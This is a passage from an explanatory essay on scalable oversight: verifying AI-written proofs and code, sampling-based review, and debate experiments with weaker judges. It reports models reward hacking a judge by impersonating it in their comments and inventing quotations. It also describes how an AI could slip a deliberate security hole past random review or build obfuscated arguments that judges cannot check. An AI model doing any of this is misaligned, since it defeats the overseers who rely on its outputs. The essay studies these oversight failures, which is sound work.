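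This answer depends on a forecast that models will remain expensive but possible to check for some time. If they quickly become impossible to check, methods designed for the first stage will not be useful for long. The boundary between the stages is also blurry. A manager who doesn't know how courts interpret "change of control" can pay a lawyer for an hour, so some of what looks like missing ability is really another expense. But hiring an expert doesn't help if no living expert can follow a step of the model's reasoning.

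### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts about 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took an unreleased model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, which seems optimistic for research at this level, checking the whole set would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work.

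OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Most people who can read such a paper can recognise a wrong sign once someone points to it, so finding this mistake required time more than exceptional ability. The error's effect on three manuscripts also suggests that reviewers should start with the results on which others depend. The withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with fatal errors could be higher, because this figure counts only those found within a day.

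Almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model had now proved. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it relied on a bizarre new construction. She asked the model Astra what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. Some of her difficulty came from scattered information, which takes time to collect, and some came from unfamiliar ideas. After only one day, it was too early to know how long those ideas would take to understand.

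### Checking a proof without reading it

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics.

People don't have to read a proof that Lean can check, but they still have to read the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly.

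Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. That is roughly 2%, the same share of the contracts that the manager can read in an hour. The manager doesn't know which 2% to read, because the decisive clause could be on any page, but the mathematicians do. Even so, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

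People also have to confirm that the code proves the advertised result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

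Finally, running the check can require a more powerful computer than the reviewer has. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, meaning one that could let it accept false proofs.

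These are small burdens compared with reading. Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that AI produced those 13 million lines in 11 days, whereas people took about 20 work-years to write 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. At one line per second, a person would need more than two years of full-time work just to look at them all.

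### A proof that people also understood

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture got both kinds of check. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then studied the proof and wrote an exposition of it.

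Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, did not yet understand the proof when he wrote about it. His *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: the proof had a Lean certificate, and experts had gone over it and understood it. Lean checks every step, including the tedious ones where a tired reader might slip, while the experts can explain why the argument works and would probably notice if it proved the wrong statement.

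The case also shows that people can check a result found by a model even if they had failed to find it themselves for well over a decade. But this was one famous conjecture, and four specialists were ready to work on it. There are not enough such specialists to check 722 manuscripts the same way.

### Code that nobody has read

Most AI-written software has no mathematical proof that it does what its users want, so its safety depends on tests and reviewers. In a survey Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-assisted code to work correctly, but 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and developers who say they check code may mean anything from a glance to a thorough review. The figures still suggest that a good deal of AI-assisted code is added without a human check, even by developers who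 doubt it.

### What a clean sample proves

If people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose reviewers pick 300 of the 100,000 monthly changes at random, spend three hours on each and find no flaws. If 1% of all changes were flawed, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, a limit found by roughly dividing three by the number of items checked. The work takes 900 hours, which fits the budget, but up to about 1,000 flawed changes could remain. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the reviewers would need to check 3,000 items without finding an error, which would take 9,000 hours.

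Small samples provide much less information. If the manager reads eight of the 400 contracts and finds no right to cancel, the manager can conclude with the same confidence only that at most about 31% of the 400 contain one.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they see. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, evaluators with a model's help found 45% of the planted flaws. If the company's reviewers did equally well and found no flaws in 300 changes, they could conclude only that the error rate was below about 2.2%.

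Deliberate errors are even harder to catch. If people check a random 300 of 100,000 changes, an AI can't know which ones they will check, but a single security hole it inserts has only a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. The AI could also choose a flaw that reviewers tend to overlook. Models already make mistakes that are easy to miss, whatever the cause. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models solved perhaps eight research problems in the First Proof test of early 2026 but also produced thousands of pages of worthless work. Some of the errors were deep inside tedious calculations.

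### How lawyers estimate what they missed

Lawyers have long dealt with more text than they can read. In American lawsuits, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents that the other requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. In computer-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program learns from these labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the lawyers read from the top until few of the documents they reach are relevant. A US federal court approved this approach in 2012.

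To estimate what they have missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the process set aside. Suppose they have found 45,000 relevant documents and set aside 900,000. They read 1,500 of the latter and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This suggests that they missed about 9,000, so they found

45,000 / (45,000 + 9,000) ≈ 83%

of the relevant documents. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 75% and 90%.

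The method works poorly when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers had found only 500, and a sample of 300 from the rest contained none, as many as 9,000 could still be missing, so the lawyers might have found anywhere from 5% to all of the relevant documents.

Without such a sample, people can badly overestimate how much they have found. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied keyword searches of about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but samples of the remainder showed that they were finding about 20%. The documents that mattered most could be among the easiest to miss. One search used the word "accident", but people who were involved, and perhaps at fault, had written about an "unfortunate situation".

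Courts require only a reasonable search, so a measured rate of missed documents can be good enough. But the manager's decision may depend on a single clause, and a program's security may depend on a single line. Reviewers may then do better if they spend part of their time on items that look suspicious. One reply to Shlegeris proposes this for code that an AI is about to run, with a trusted model selecting what people should see. The reviewers then depend on that model to flag the dangerous line. Checking a random sample of the code it passed can reveal frequent misses but probably not a rare one.

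## Do findings about reading carry over to reasoning the judge cannot follow?

Debate has helped judges more reliably when they lacked access to a text than when they lacked the ability to assess the reasoning. The main study of both situations, from 2024, found little benefit when judges could see everything the debaters could. Experiments in 2026 found larger gains, mostly where a model could point to an error that the judge could check.

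### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2024, when they tried the same methods on nine sets of two-option questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets (QuALITY, BoolQ and one version of GPQA) used an article hidden from the judge. Five had no article and covered exam subjects, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and GPQA's science questions without the explanations. The ninth combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

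Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without an article.

| Judge | Three sets with a hidden article | Five sets with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
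| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage to overcome when there was no article. On the five sets with nothing hidden, debate beat consultancy for the middle two judges, but consultancy was a weak baseline, and debate offered little or nothing beyond what those judges could do alone.

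When the task included an article, every judge did best by reading it. Even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a much stronger model's arguments about it. The manager can't read a million tokens, but the result shows that debate made up for only part of what the judges lost by not reading the article.

Kenton and colleagues call the judge in earlier debate experiments "artificially" limited because the experimenters withhold a text that the judge could have used. They have two further doubts about QuALITY. In earlier experiments with it, extra rounds of debate did not help, so the task may not reward pointing out an opponent's mistakes, which is supposed to be debate's main advantage. People who supervise a superhuman system may also have no equivalent of the program that confirms quotations.

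More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy when an article was hidden from the judge, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Without a hidden article, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy varied less too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when the debaters are their only source of facts.

Developers had trained the study's four models mostly to answer questions directly, and nobody had trained them to debate or to judge debates. All four are also old by now. These limits weaken the case a sceptic could make from the study, which is that debate is mainly a way to pass on text, so we can learn little from its success with hidden stories about supervising a better reasoner.

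### People who lacked facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. Each of 507 people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. The statements in one pair differed on whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

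The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the percentages for the main one correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. Even 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

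Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain than people did.

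The human result counts against the view that debate needs a secret text and a quotation checker. But the participants lacked facts that the debaters could tell them, so they were more like a judge who hasn't read a story than one who can't follow an argument. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because of the subject matter and did not require many steps of reasoning.

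### Judges who could see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested reasoning more directly, with 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer chose its own answer and had no critic.

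The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
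| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but a critic made it much better at judging solutions. This is stronger evidence against the sceptical reading than Carro and colleagues' result, because the judge already had all the information. The critic could point out an inconsistency in the proposed grid or, in programming, an input for which the program gave the wrong output. Such evidence resembles a quotation because checking it takes much less skill than finding it, which is beyond the judge's ability.

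Where critics helped, they lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. On the programming problems, using a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not benefit. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to confirm the explanation, and the successful pairs were also the most capable.

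### Training against a weaker judge

Debate is supposed to help most as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is similar to RLHF, but a model supplies the ratings. The risk is reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the rater's mistakes instead of doing better work.

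The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques and earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Neither version used correct answers in training, but the researchers used them to measure accuracy on other problems.

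By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, and the model's accuracy fell from its peak while its ratings rose.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was also higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

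(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

These gains did not depend on any hidden text, and inference-only experiments like those of 2024 could not have detected them. But debate worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a word limit can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

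A separate test gives the sceptic some support. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A model can evidently recognise a mistake well before it can get a weaker judge to see it.

Kenton and colleagues also list ways their setup differs from supervising superhuman AI. Their judge and trained model have similar designs and training data, whereas a gap between people and a much stronger system may lead to other kinds of failure. However, companies may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make this similarity realistic. Every problem had a definite answer, and persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to resist in areas that involve value judgments. The study also measured only final answers, which a model can reach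 through faulty reasoning.

The gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervised was also small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, eight percentage points below the model's best score.

### A quotation and a step in an argument

A judge who has all the relevant information can still reach the wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates about simple logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. In the story debates between people, by contrast, nearly half of the wrong verdicts occurred because the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Better debaters can fix that problem, but they may not be able to help a judge who doesn't recognise a correct objection.

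Suppose the manager has to settle a dispute about a 500-page contract, which would take almost 17 hours to read. One model says a clause on page 412 lets the customer cancel. The other quotes a definition on page 3 and an exception on page 487. The manager can read those three pages in six minutes and will probably see who is right.

A 500-page proof in a new mathematical theory would be harder for the manager to judge than the contract. Suppose one model says that a line on page 412 follows from a property of certain objects, which are defined on page 40 in terms of other objects from page 12. The other model replies that the property fails in one unusual case. The manager could read those pages in six minutes, as with the contract, and still not know which model is right. To judge the objection, the manager would have to learn the theory well enough to know what its definitions imply, which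 might take months or be impossible.

The contract also limits the dispute because its text was fixed before the models began to argue. Neither model can add to it, and a program can confirm that a quotation is genuine. In the dispute over the proof, by contrast, a model defending the disputed line has to supply further argument, and each new step may use another concept unfamiliar to the judge. A proof checker such as Lean can settle the dispute if someone has translated the argument into a form it accepts, but most scientific or strategic reasoning cannot be checked this way.

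The contrast is not absolute. A contract can depend on how courts interpret "change of control", and an advanced proof can fail because of a wrong sign. Difficult reasoning sometimes comes with evidence that is easy to check. Suppose a model multiplies two huge tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and reports the result as *C*. The judge can pick a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and test whether

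*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If *C* is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half of the time, so five tests leave a chance of about 3% of accepting a wrong result. The judge doesn't need to know how the model worked it out.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses this test as an example of how a person can check an argument they could not have produced. Its guarantees hold only if every check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers, and the person's error rate has a known upper limit. Nobody can supply either number for a disputed step in an unfamiliar theory. Breaking the argument into small pieces may not help. In a 2020 experiment that the paper cites, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

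### When neither side can find the flaw

Alice won the debate about the cigarettes because she knew which page Bob had miscounted, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after studying debates between people.

Their simplest example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but finding the two factors can be beyond any computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater divides that range into 1,000 intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but cannot tell which one, and has a 0.1% chance of picking it at random. If the judge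 checks any other interval, it will contain no factor, which supports the dishonest debater.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which nobody can find a mistake, because honest arguments can look the same. If an honest argument has 100 steps, and a judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the chance that all of them are right is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The dishonest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, just as the honest debater did about the intervals.

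Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why errors in the opponent's argument would be so hard to find. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, where they could build misleading arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Defending that claim the same way, and repeating the process, produces a long argument with false steps that even the debater can't locate. The only easy way to find the flaw was to go through every step.

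They also explain why expert knowledge is hard to defend in a debate. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of concepts and instincts formed over many years. Writing out the reasons in steps a layperson can check may produce a much longer argument, organised so differently from the expert's own thinking that the expert can't find the errors in it.

Experiments with hidden stories leave out this problem almost entirely. A debater who suspects a mistake about a 5,000-word story can reread the story and find the passage that exposes it. A similar problem could arise with a million-token document if the opposing model keeps missing the decisive clause, but someone who read every page could still find it.

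### Debating with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has rated too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. After the last round, the judge decides a claim simple enough to check. If Alice was right about whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low, she gets a larger reward the further off it was.

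Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits her argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice chooses to dispute will probably be true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim in the same way, his estimates at the next level will probably be off by only about one point. Her reward stays small because she can't show that any of his estimates is badly wrong.

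This makes things harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can also give low probabilities to the claims in a correct argument. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, which means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any one claim,

where ρ is a fairly small number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the conclusion that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A 1% chance of error in each study can then overturn the conclusion at most 4% of the time. But if an argument has 100 steps and all of them must be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time, if exactly one step is always wrong but it is equally likely to be any of them.

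If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their method can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. An honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average with not much more computing power than she has. But in their proof, the computing power he needs grows by a factor of about eight for each additional claim at each level.

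Stability proved hard to define. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a faulty definition, which three of the authors later corrected.

The rules proposed by Li and colleagues, which let Bob object to overly sensitive arguments, give a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument: honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. If every level of an argument is like the drug example, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, and so at least a one in 1,024 chance of doing so at all five levels. The debaters would have to repeat the debate a few thousand times to be fairly sure of exposing the error. That is still far fewer than the number of claims to check if each claim split into 99 others, which would be about 9.5 billion at the fifth level.

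Evidence about drugs or historical causes may often be stable, since no single study or document decides the question. A 500-page proof is usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate it. The claim that none of the 400 contracts lets a customer cancel is just as unstable, but an opposing model can find a clause that disproves it just by reading.

### What carries over

Judges face some of the same difficulties whether they lack a text or lack ability. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This answer was correct 88% of the time with a hidden article and 84% without one. In both settings, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent could reply, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones.

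Models also mislead judges in similar ways. In the story experiments, a model trained to win approval invented quotations full of statistics. In the mathematics experiments, when the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking and added bold type and capital letters. A program that checks quotations could have caught the invented ones, so at least one tool from hidden-text experiments would be useful for reasoning too. It would not have helped with the critic's unfair objections to the wording of problems.

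Misplaced confidence also occurs in both settings. Consultancy made Carro and colleagues' participants more confident without making them more accurate, much as online research did in Recchia and colleagues' study. After debates, confidence still helped predict accuracy, but less than it did with hidden stories. Participants who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% for Khan and colleagues' judges.

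*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' success in debates rose with their general ability on QuALITY, where they could not see the story, and on sets of logic questions and common misconceptions, where nothing was hidden. Their success hardly changed on BoolQ, where the article was hidden, so the trend does not require a hidden text and does not always appear with one.

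Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 10 games out of 11. They allowed intermediate steps, with each newly trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for detecting sabotaged code. Both rates fell further as the overseen model became stronger.

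The table compares four situations a judge might face. In the expert knowledge case, some people understand the subject but the judge does not. In the superhuman reasoning case, no person can follow the argument, however long they study it.

| Feature | Hidden text | Timed text | Expert knowledge | Superhuman reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time would let the judge settle the question alone | Only with access to the text | Yes | Often, after long study | No |
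| The judge understands the key evidence when it is pointed out | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Only if it has a simple form |
| A program can confirm that the evidence is genuine | Yes, for quotations | Yes, for quotations | Sometimes | Mainly for formal proofs and code |
| The judge can look for evidence the models left out | No | Briefly | To some extent | Very little |
| An opposing model can find the flaw in a wrong answer | Usually, in short texts | Usually, in short texts | Often | Not reliably |
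| Experimenters can find out the right answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, from experts | Only if there is an independent check |
| Models can present evidence selectively | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A persuasive argument can make the judge too confident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
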